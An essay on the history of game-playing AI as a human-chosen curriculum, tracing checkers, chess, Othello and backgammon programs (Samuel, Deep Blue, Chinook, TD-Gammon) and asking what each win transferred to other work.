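# The games set for AI, from checkers and chess to StarCraft, as a curriculum chosen by people

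## The sequence of games and how to judge what each win produced

AI researchers have used games as test problems since before computers could play them. They pick a game that strong human players find demanding, build a program to play it, and match the program against a champion. Once the program wins, they turn to another game. Between the early 1990s and 2019, programs beat champions or professionals at checkers, chess, Othello, Go, poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. A game chosen this way becomes a grand challenge, a publicly declared target that a research community agrees to work towards.

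Games attract AI researchers partly for practical reasons. Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that the rules limit what a researcher has to model and that a win or a loss gives an undisputed measure of progress. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that biologists breed because its generations are short. The comparison expressed a hope that researchers could learn about intelligence in general from chess, as biologists hope to learn about life in general from the fly.

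### The main targets and wins

The first chess programs existed only on paper. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, presented a plan for one in 1949. Alan Turing and David Champernowne finished one in 1950. Because no machine could run it, Turing worked through its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour a move. Christopher Strachey's checkers program of 1951 could play a complete game at reasonable speed on a real computer. For these pioneers, the achievement was getting to the end of a game. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, some computer scientists in the 1950s expected a program to beat the world chess champion by 1967, but none did until 1997.

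Work on checkers, chess, Atari, Go, poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II mostly overlapped, although Go did follow chess. Plaat describes Go as the next benchmark game after the chess champion's defeat in 1997. According to *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020), researchers had proposed real-time strategy games, the family that includes StarCraft, as a challenge by 2003. That was thirteen years before a program beat a top Go player. In 2015 the London company DeepMind had a program that learned Atari video games but still failed badly at some of them, and in October of that year it was already testing its Go program against the European champion. A poker program beat four professionals in January 2017, four months before the last of the big Go matches, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates to May. When Buro named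 StarCraft II as the next big milestone in *Game AI Challenges* (2018), a set of lecture slides, the American laboratory OpenAI already had a strong Dota 2 program. That program beat a professional team twice in 2019, as VentureBeat reported in a survey of the field in January 2022.

| Year | Game | Program | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Backgammon | TD-Gammon (Gerald Tesauro) | Played at the level of the best humans | Plaat |
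| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook (University of Alberta) | Took the man–machine world title | Plaat |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue (IBM) | Beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | Plaat |
| 1997 | Othello | Logistello (Michael Buro) | Beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0 | Buro |
| 2007 | Checkers | Chinook | Solved the game: perfect play is a draw | Buro |
| 2015 | Atari 2600 | DQN (DeepMind) | Reached human level in most of 49 games | AI Index |
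| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Plaat |
| 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon) | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | AI Index |
| 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Beat amateur teams under restricted rules | AI Index |
| 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Beat a professional team twice | VentureBeat |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Beat a top professional player | AI Index |

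A program can win a famous match years before programs master the game, so the dates of these wins are less firm than they look. Four years after Deep Blue's victory, Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, still rated chess programs only as comparable to the human world champion, while he rated checkers, Othello and Scrabble programs above the best people. Buro dates the end of human competitiveness in chess to 2007. StarCraft II is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that a computer can issue commands faster than any person. Korzekwa, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, places AlphaStar at a broadly high professional level but warns that it compares less well with people when it is limited to human speed.

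### How the programs choose moves and learn

Most programs for board games combine tree search with an evaluation function. Tree search lists the legal moves from the current position, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. The evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops, in chess largely by counting pieces. In the classic design, the program then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always finds the strongest reply. A chess position offers about 35 moves on Plaat's figures, so looking ahead two moves for each side means about 1.5 million continuations (35⁴). A Go position offers about 250, which makes about 3.9 billion. There was also no quick and reliable way to score a Go position, and programs built on the chess design stayed at amateur level.

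Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formulation, in which the program observes a state at each step, chooses an action according to its policy (a rule that gives every available action a probability), and receives a numerical reward. The aim is to find a policy with the largest expected total reward over the episode. In a board game the reward may be only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the program has to work out which of its moves contributed to the result.

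In self-play, a program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions. Arthur Samuel used self-play in his checkers program in the 1950s. TD-Gammon's neural network started with random settings, so at first both sides moved at random. The network improved by learning from the results.

Games also differ in what the players can see. Chess, checkers and Go are games of perfect information, in which everything that matters is visible on the board. In poker, players can't see their opponents' cards. In StarCraft II, they can't see most of the map, and they act at the same time. A program playing such games has to choose well across all the situations it might be in, so it can't simply search a tree of moves from a known position.

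A curriculum is a sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate it with Quick Chess, a children's game that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and builds up in stages to full chess. People make most curricula for reinforcement learning by hand. Self-play produces one as a by-product, because the opponent gets stronger as the program improves. A sequence of challenges that a learning system generates for itself is called an autocurriculum. To be open-ended, a system must also keep producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) counts AlphaGo as open-ended, because it kept finding ways to play that surprised experts and that they could learn from. The paper also calls AlphaGo narrow. People had invented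 Go, and AlphaGo's discoveries stayed within the game's rules.

Outside games, people also set programs a benchmark ladder, a series of benchmarks in which they add a harder one once programs beat the current one. The AI Index tracks a short ladder in reading comprehension. On SQuAD, a test made of questions about Wikipedia passages, the best score rose from 67 in August 2016 to 95 in May 2019. Partly because scores rose so quickly, researchers released SQuAD2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the passages do not answer. Scores on it rose from 62 to 90 in thirteen months. A self-improving AI agent needs a score of this kind because it changes its own code, prompts, tools or training and keeps the changes that score better. If the score comes from a benchmark ladder, people have already decided what counts as better.

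### Buro's loop and the people who run it

Michael Buro, who wrote Logistello, summarized the practice in three steps on a slide: pick a decision domain in which humans dominate, work on a system that performs as well or better, and "Goto 1". He gives the reason below them: "The hope is that this process converges to AGI." AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Buro's slides contain no argument that the process converges on anything, and it could equally keep producing specialized programs for as long as there are games left.

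The loop also leaves out the people who choose the games, and their reasons may have little to do with learning. Mike Cook, a game designer and AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that a good target has a clear benchmark one can claim to have beaten, is at least vaguely known to people who do not play, and feels meaningful to beat. All three conditions concern the audience. Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus, proposed a better test in the same article: whether the techniques needed to play well are harder for machines than for people. Some complicated games are poor targets by that test. Bots have beaten human players at the shooting game Counter-Strike since the 1990s, because fast reflexes and accurate aim matter a lot in it.

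The simulator and the score come from people too. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) notes that a board game is easy to code and runs at millions of moves per second. That speed makes large-scale trial and error practical. For video games, researchers rely on an industry that builds rich, well-tuned environments for commercial reasons, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) treats as a benefit to the field. StarCraft's publisher also released more than a million recorded human games.

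Redesigning the algorithm took the longest. Buro's slides describe the state of computer Go in 2006: "We had no idea how to tackle this domain effectively with computers." That changed with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations where the older method tried to cover them all, and deep neural networks. Researchers invented both without any contribution from a chess program.

Someone then has to declare the target finished, which can take negotiation. The Chinook team learned this when the American and English draughts associations refused to sanction its program's title match against the champion Marion Tinsley because, according to *CHINOOK* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996), they did not want a computer playing for a human title. The declaration can also come early. OpenAI Five mastered 16 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters, and VentureBeat reports that players below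 champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. By 2022 OpenAI was using games less as benchmarks and had shifted its attention to language, among other fields.

### Three kinds of transfer

The AI Index warns that the results in its list of milestones "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". That is right about the results themselves, but "generalize" covers several things, and a game project can do well at one and fail at another.

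Agent transfer means that the trained program itself performs well on a task it was not trained on. This is rare. According to VentureBeat's survey, a program with expert skill at StarCraft II cannot play a similar game at any level of competence. The best example of agent transfer is AdA, a DeepMind agent from outside the sequence of famous games. It trained on a space of 25 billion small task variants in a simulated 3D world, and Hughes and colleagues report that it became more skilled at tasks held back from its training. Those tasks belonged to the same simulated world, so they differed only modestly from the training tasks.

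Algorithm transfer means that the same learning method succeeds on another task after training again from scratch. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is the standard example. DeepMind used one method to train separate, strong programs for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, so the chess program had no training in Go.

In method transfer, people carry ideas, tools or whole teams from a game project into work outside games. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (Risi and Preuss, 2020) lists robotics and chemical synthesis as areas where advances from game research have begun to spread. Claims of method transfer need the most care because they are the easiest to make. For example, VentureBeat's list of uses for reinforcement learning ranges from chip design to ad selection, but it does not trace each use back to a game, and some might have come about without games.

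### Skill, generality and the question of the pupil

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, explained why agents rarely transfer to other tasks. Skill at a fixed task depends on how well a system generalises, how much knowledge its makers build in, and how much practice it gets. Developers can increase the last two almost at will, so they can "buy" a high score, in Chollet's word, for a system that hardly generalises at all, and no one can tell from the score alone that they have done so.

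A program can become skilled at a game through built-in knowledge or through large amounts of practice. Deep Blue had an opening library prepared by grandmasters, and Chinook had a database with the correct result for every position of eight or fewer pieces. OpenAI Five gained its skill mainly through practice, playing 180 years of games per day for weeks. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its makers anticipated, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests built on his idea, still argues that skill at particular tasks is an unreliable proxy for intelligence because it can come from prior knowledge or practice.

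*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, agrees with Chollet that training data and prior knowledge can inflate a score at chess or Go, but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, as his definition has it. One can reject that definition and still accept that a win at Go, taken alone, is weak evidence of ability at anything else.

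His argument is about programs, but people were learning too. In a curriculum, as Narvekar and colleagues use the word, the learner takes what it acquired in one task into the next, as a child takes the movement of pawns from the small board to the full one. That did not happen between chess and Go, since AlphaGo did not start from Deep Blue's chips or evaluation weights. Instead, people carried ideas from project to project. Jonathan Schaeffer began Chinook because his experience with chess programs convinced him that the technology for championship checkers already existed. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, told Science News (1997) that in computer chess "the good ideas went from one generation to the next" while the bad ones fizzled out. Plaat describes the history of games research as one of researchers learning how to build algorithms that learn.

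On this evidence, the research community was the one learning from the games. This is less clear for the later games, where self-play let programs discover much of what experts had once written in by hand, and where AlphaZero needed far less rebuilding between games than Deep Blue would have. Each game therefore raises the question of how much of the learning took place in the program and how much in the people who rebuilt it for the next game. A self-improving agent working through a series of benchmarks would have to do both kinds of learning.

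## Checkers and chess, 1950 to 2007

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped the solution would "act as a wedge" on more significant problems of a similar kind. His examples included designing electrical circuits, routing telephone calls, translating languages, making decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrating a melody. He thought these problems, like chess, deal with things other than numbers, require trial and error, and have solutions that range from good to bad rather than being simply right or wrong.

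Besides its clear rules, chess had the advantage of being difficult but not impossibly so, and people generally believed that playing it well required thinking. Shannon expected that if a program played well, people would have to either accept that a machine could think or narrow their definition of thinking. The Computer History Museum traces the game's reputation to a Western tradition that ranked logic and problem-solving above physical, emotional and social abilities.

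In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, made a much riskier claim than Shannon's. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The claim fails if there is a way to play excellent chess without doing most of what people do when they think. Shannon had allowed for this possibility by advising against designing the machine's strategy "in our own image". He wanted the strategy to suit a computer, which is fast and accurate but poor at recognizing familiar situations.

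Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly falls somewhere between the two. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, repeated it so often that many people credit him with it. Jonathan Schaeffer of the Chinook project did so when he spoke to Wagner (2017) for *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games*. Geneticists can learn about people from flies because inheritance works in much the same way in both. Chess can serve AI in the same way only if whatever makes a program good at chess is also at work in other kinds of intelligence.

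### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Shannon ruled out perfect play. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so a program has to stop searching early and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's sample evaluation function gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the same total for the opponent. He called the last two weights his own rough estimates.

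To choose a move from such scores, the program works backwards from the positions where its search stopped. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. High scores favour White. Black's best reply leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should play the first. This method is called minimax because Black minimizes the score and White maximizes it. The program repeats these two steps for as many moves as it has time to examine.

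Alpha-beta pruning finds a move of the same value as plain minimax while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the program has found that White's first move in Shannon's example is worth +1, and the first reply it scores to the second move is worth −7. It can drop the second move immediately, because Black can choose that reply, so the other two replies can't raise the move's value above −7. If the same thing happens with the third move, the program has scored five positions where plain minimax scores nine. In a deeper search, it keeps two bounds: alpha, the score that one side can already be sure of, and beta, the most that the other side will allow. It abandons any line that falls outside them.

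How much this saves depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If each position offers *b* moves, the search goes *d* plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), and the best move always comes first, the number of final positions falls from *b*ᵈ to

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down. The exponent halves because the program has to try every move for only one side at a time, against a single good answer from the other. For chess, with 35 moves per position and 8 plies (four moves by each side), the difference is enormous:

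| Method | Final positions | Time at 200 million positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full minimax | 35⁸ ≈ 2.25 trillion | about 3 hours 8 minutes |
| Ideal alpha-beta | 2 × 35⁴ − 1 ≈ 3 million | about 0.015 seconds |

No program prunes its search perfectly, since it would have to know the best move before searching for it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that his program had about 6 moves to consider in an average checkers position. Pruning alone cut this to an effective 4. Sorting the moves by promise with a shallow search first cut it to 2.6, not far above the theoretical limit of about 2.45, the square root of 6.

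### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, wanted computers to learn from experience so that programmers would not have to spell out every solution. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him focus more on learning. He also wanted an activity with definite rules, and noted that many economically important problems have none. He wrote that a program could in principle work out the rules as part of its learning, but that this complication might well be left for later.

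Samuel's evaluation function was a weighted sum of several features of a position, such as how many squares a player's pieces could move to. Samuel chose the features, and the program learned the weights.

The program learned partly by playing against itself. One version, A, adjusted its coefficients after each move, while its opponent, B, kept the same ones for the whole game. For each adjustment, the program compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by searching several moves ahead. The deeper score was usually the better estimate, so A shifted its coefficients to bring the immediate score closer to it. If A won, B took over A's coefficients and the contest began again. If A kept failing, the procedure made an arbitrary change to A and continued. This let the program improve without anyone telling it which moves were good.

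Samuel's program also learned by rote, storing positions from its games with the scores its searches had given them. If a three-ply search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-ply search, the result was in effect a six-ply search. This worked only after Samuel had lowered each score slightly for every ply it moved back up the tree. Until then, a quick win scored no higher than a slow one, so the program could wander among winning positions without finishing the game.

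After 8 to 10 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel, who wrote it. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel deliberately gave it no standard openings, and self-play generated its opponents, but he set the goal himself by specifying that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He explained that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

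Samuel found that progress with the coefficients soon levelled off, and he blamed the "man-generated list" of features. In 1967 the program used 27 of them. He had consulted some of the world's best players, but they could not put most of what they knew into words, and he had found no effective way for the program to invent its own features. He then replaced the weighted sum with tables that captured how features interact. The tables looked promising until players below master strength found their limits. In a footnote he observed that people were doing the learning when they improved the program's pruning methods. He added that it would be nice to hand that task to the computer, but nobody had found a practical way.

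Publicity overstated the strength of Samuel's checkers program. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. According to Schaeffer's analysis, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey was not yet a state champion, and the position was a draw until he abandoned his back row. The program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. An encyclopedia entry, *Samuel's Checkers Player*, still says that it beat one of America's best players.

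Because of the exaggeration, researchers believed checkers had been solved and neglected it for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main scientific funding agency why it had rejected his request to fund AI research with checkers. The official began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

### Faster search and Deep Blue

Chess got most of the attention instead, and chess programmers had to decide how to use limited computing time. Shannon had described a type A program, which examines every move to a fixed depth, and a type B program, which examines only promising moves but follows them further. He expected type A to be slow and weak. Good players look at few lines, and a chess master in an experiment he cited considered 44 positions before choosing a move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B remained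 the favourite until the 1970s, when faster machines and better search methods put type A programs ahead.

Selective programs discarded moves that looked terrible, including some that were strong, and extra speed could not fix this. A full search finds those strong moves if it goes deep enough. In the 1970s, according to the Computer History Museum, chess programs got better whenever computers got faster, without new ideas in the software. By the 1980s, progress came mainly from special hardware.

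In a 2012 paper, the historian Nathan Ensmenger asked whether chess really was the *Drosophila* of AI. He argued that chess shaped AI as the fruit fly had shaped genetics, where biologists came to study the questions that flies were good for answering. In his account, once researchers had made chess their measure of intelligence, they put their effort into the deep search that won games, although this had little to do with how people play. His argument is hard to test, because we can't know how AI research in the 1970s would have developed around a different game. But it fits the change from type B to type A, which took programs further from human methods as their results improved.

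Deep Blue came out of that line of work. Feng-hsiung Hsu began its predecessor, Deep Thought, at Carnegie Mellon University. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his goals was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle, the Bell Labs chess computer, a thousand times faster. He and Murray Campbell continued the project at IBM. The 1997 version ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chips, which supplied most of its computing power. Each chip generated chess moves, scored positions and ran an alpha-beta search in its own circuits. According to Schaeffer, the machine examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two, though Campbell gave Wagner a figure of 100 million for the machine.

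Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit Deep Blue's success to its speed, and also to a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which look deeper along selected lines. Much of this came from people, according to *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022). The evaluation function had about 8,000 terms with hand-tuned weights. An opening book drew on more than 700,000 grandmaster games, and an endgame database took over once five or fewer pieces remained. Between the opening and the endgame, the machine usually searched 6 to 8 moves ahead and occasionally as far as 20.

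Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under normal tournament conditions, but lost the match 4–2. IBM's team then redesigned the chip and brought in more grandmasters to work on the machine's chess knowledge. In the May 1997 rematch, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. Three draws followed, and Deep Blue won the sixth game and the match.

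People still disagree about why Deep Blue won. The Computer History Museum holds that it used mostly the software techniques of twenty years earlier and won mainly because it was faster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later cited it as a case of computation beating built-in human knowledge. Epstein reports that the grandmasters received much of the credit for the improvement over 1996. The matches can't settle the question, because the team improved the hardware and the chess knowledge together and the final margin was a single game. Speed clearly made such a machine possible. But Deep Blue owed its openings, its endgames and 8,000 evaluation terms to people, so it is a weaker example of computation winning alone than AlphaZero, which taught itself chess twenty years later.

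### Chinook and the proof that checkers is a draw

Chinook had a harder opponent, relative to its game, than Deep Blue did. Its opponent, Marion Tinsley, had lost only a handful of games in four decades. Schaeffer told Wagner that in a 1991 exhibition game he made the move Chinook recommended, and Tinsley at once said, "You're going to regret that." Schaeffer trusted the program, which was looking 20 moves ahead. A few moves later Chinook's score favoured Tinsley, and soon afterwards Schaeffer resigned. He later worked out that a search would have had to look 64 moves ahead to prove the move was bad.

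Tinsley and Chinook played a title match in London in 1992, which Tinsley won with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. The first six games of their 1994 rematch were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, which gave Chinook the man–machine title by forfeit, and he died of cancer the following year. Chinook never won a completed match against him, but Schaeffer counts 1994 as the first time a program achieved supremacy in any game. He points out that Chinook had earned its title match in tournaments, while Deep Blue played Kasparov only in exhibitions.

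Schaeffer's team turned to the question of how checkers ends if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to examine one by one. The team started from positions with very few pieces and worked backwards, computing the correct result for every position with ten pieces or fewer. These 39 trillion positions make up less than one ten-millionth of the total. The team then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions whose results they had already computed.

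The forward search could skip most positions for the same reason that alpha-beta pruning can. To prove that Black can at least draw, one needs only a single adequate move for Black at each turn, but must consider every move White might make. A second proof with the sides exchanged shows that White can at least draw. Together, the proofs show that perfect play ends in a draw, a result the team announced in 2007. This is a weak solution because it guarantees the result only from the starting position, while a strong solution would give the best move in every legal position. The work used up to 200 computers over 14 years, according to *Changing the Game* (Riczu, 2016). *One Jump Ahead* (Schaeffer, 2008) gives 18 years for the whole project.

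The unfinished match had left open whether Tinsley could beat Chinook, but the proof also showed that even at his best he could not have beaten the finished program. Yet Chinook had come to play perfectly with, in Epstein's words, "no learning". Samuel's program learned but lost to the champions, whereas Chinook and Deep Blue became unbeatable or nearly so while people did almost all the learning for them.

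### What the two games produced elsewhere

Deep Blue could only play chess. Its chips had the rules of the game built into their circuits, so the agent could not transfer to other tasks. Its makers acknowledged this limit, remarking that Kasparov would have the sense to run if the building caught fire, while the machine would stay where it was.

Riczu writes that Deep Blue's technology led to Blue Gene, a supercomputer for problems such as protein folding, and to Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The link to Blue Gene is plausible, because both machines split a large calculation among many processors, but Riczu names no component or method that passed from one to the other. The link to Watson is weaker, because chess search has little to contribute to the way Watson worked. Eric Brown of IBM explained to Wagner that Watson drew possible answers, and evidence for them,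 from an enormous store of encyclopedias, books and news articles. IBM clearly did reuse the format of a televised or widely reported match between its computer and famous champions.

Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter with a total of $77,147 over two games, and IBM then applied the technology to medicine. In 2016 Riczu called it a "future AI doctor". That same year the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston put its Watson project on hold, and University of Texas auditors found that the project had cost about $62 million and had not been used with patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that a separate Watson product for cancer care had given unsafe and incorrect treatment advice. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell its Watson Health business's data and software to an investment firm.

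Choosing a cancer treatment was less like playing *Jeopardy!* than Watson's victory made it seem. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, usually already written down somewhere, and the host says at once whether a contestant is right. A cancer patient's records are incomplete, specialists may disagree about the treatment, and the outcome can take years to appear. The victory was evidence that Watson could handle difficult language, but little evidence that it could handle these problems.

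McCarthy was disappointed by chess even before Watson. Reviewing a book about Deep Blue in *Science* in 1997, he complained that competition and commerce had pushed aside the scientific use of chess. He compared this to geneticists organizing fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them. He had hoped that chess would yield theories of how to reproduce human intelligence, but Deep Blue won through fast search, without any such theory.

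The wide use of search is poor evidence that chess research was useful elsewhere, though people usually cite it as such. The Computer History Museum gives good examples of search in database queries, web search and satellite navigation, but the route-finding method it names, A*, came from work on a robot called Shakey. Alpha-beta pruning also owes less to chess than it appears to. Samuel noted in 1967 that it is a special case of branch and bound, a technique for ruling out whole groups of solutions at once, which people had "rediscovered many times" and were using for industrial planning problems. Many of the machines on Shannon's list now exist, but the best translation programs learned from text and owe nothing to minimax.

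Computer chess tournaments did improve search methods. Programmers there freely shared their techniques for ordering moves, storing positions and deepening a search step by step, and these became standard tools for board games. This was a limited form of algorithm transfer, because people had to supply a new evaluation function for each game. Samuel's idea of adjusting a program's estimates towards what a deeper search finds transferred more widely, even though his program never beat a champion. *Samuel's Checkers Player* calls his tuning of the evaluation function's coefficients the first successful application of what is now reinforcement learning.

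## Backgammon and competitions with unseen games, 1992 to 2014

Chinook and Deep Blue depended on people who knew a great deal about checkers and chess. In the early 1990s, two researchers tried to reduce this dependence. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program that taught itself to judge positions. Barney Pell, then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a contest in games that programmers had not seen in advance.

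### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race to move their 15 pieces each along a track of 24 points and off the board. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, but a player can't land on a point held by two or more enemy pieces. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken any pieces off wins a gammon, which counts double.

Dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counts 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so every extra ply multiplies the work by several hundred. A strong program has to judge positions well without looking far ahead. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned to do this from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. But experts sometimes changed their minds about what good play was,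 and he wanted to see what a neural network could learn without them.

TD-Gammon's network takes in a position and estimates how likely each side is to win an ordinary game or a gammon. The program scores every legal move this way and plays the best one, for both sides. After each move it adjusts the network's weights, *w*, by temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton had developed:

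*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*ₖ, summed over *k* = 1, …, *t*

Here *Y*ₜ is the network's estimate at step *t*, α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇*Y*ₖ measures how much each weight affects the estimate for position *k*. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning in one position and 60% in the next. The formula treats the 0.1 difference as an error in the earlier estimate and changes the weights to raise that estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If λ is 0.5, the position just before the 50% one gets half the correction, and the position before that gets a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

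Samuel's checkers program had corrected its scores in a similar way, but Samuel had programmed it to treat having more pieces as good, whereas TD-Gammon learned only from the rules and the results. Its first games were random and could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit lone enemy pieces and protect its own. The best network of this kind matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, by Tesauro's count. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the number as 300,000.

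Tesauro called these experiments "completely knowledge-free", which is nearly true. According to the textbook, though, his 198-number encoding of the board had separate inputs for a lone piece, which the opponent can hit, and a group of two or more, which the opponent can't. For version 1.0, the first to play champions, he also added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon. The match results below come from Tesauro, except the one for version 3.0, which comes from the textbook, as do the numbers of training games.

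| Version | Self-play games | Search depth | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 plies | Several top players | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 plies | Bill Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 plies | Neil Kazaross | +6 points in 20 games |

On these figures, the 1992 version, 2.0, was a little weaker than the best people, and version 2.1 was about level with them. The samples are small for a game with dice. Robertie trailed until the last game of his 40-game session, when he went ahead. According to *TD Gammon*, an encyclopedia article, version 3.1 lost to Davis by 8 points over 100 games in 1998, although a computer analysis found that it had lost less through its choice of moves than he had. Such an analysis plays out each candidate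 position thousands of times with different dice rolls, so it depends partly on how well the analysing program plays.

Experts also learned from TD-Gammon. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed to try to build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated it better to separate the two rearmost pieces. A few top players won tournaments with this move, and the old one almost disappeared. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, thought the program's judgement in unclear positions was far better than his own. He found it weaker in positions where a person could calculate the answer, which was the opposite of the chess computers he knew.

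### How much of the learning was due to the game

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University doubted that temporal-difference learning deserved most of the credit. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they trained a similar network by hill-climbing, starting with all 3,980 weights at zero. At each step they copied the network, made small random changes to the copy's weights, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won enough of them, at first three out of four, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. This procedure does not work out which estimates were wrong, but after 100,000 steps the network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network won about 45%.

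Pollack and Blair attributed most of the success to self-play and the nature of backgammon. Self-play supplied an opponent of the right strength at every stage, and networks that trained against a fixed opponent learned less. Backgammon keeps the result open for a long time. In their network's games, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% until the opposing pieces had passed each other, so a player could still learn something from almost any move. In many other tasks, an early blunder settles the outcome. Backgammon also has no draws, whereas two copies of a chess program can drift into playing for them.

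The hill-climbing needed more human attention than its simplicity suggests. Pollack and Blair twice raised the number of wins they required of a copy, and they chose when to do so by watching the first run. When they repeated the run ten times on the same schedule, only one network was competitive. When they instead tied the increases to how often the copies were winning, all ten were competitive.

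Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied by testing his own 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one closest in size to theirs won almost 56% of its games, and a larger one won 60%. He put the gap between 56% and their 40–45% at about 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value regardless of the other features. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41%, and its weights were still so small that it could hardly have computed anything but a linear function.

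His reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached a similar level. It is less effective against the argument about backgammon, because he had found that a linear function plays better than a typical human beginner and that a network learns one early. A crude method can therefore make a lot of progress in this game. Evolution could also produce stronger players than Pollack and Blair's. In 2005, *GP-Gammon* described a program that was evolved by a different technique and won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. Temporal-difference learning was the better method in the 1998 comparison, but other methods could reach the same standard.

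### Why the method did not carry over to chess and Go

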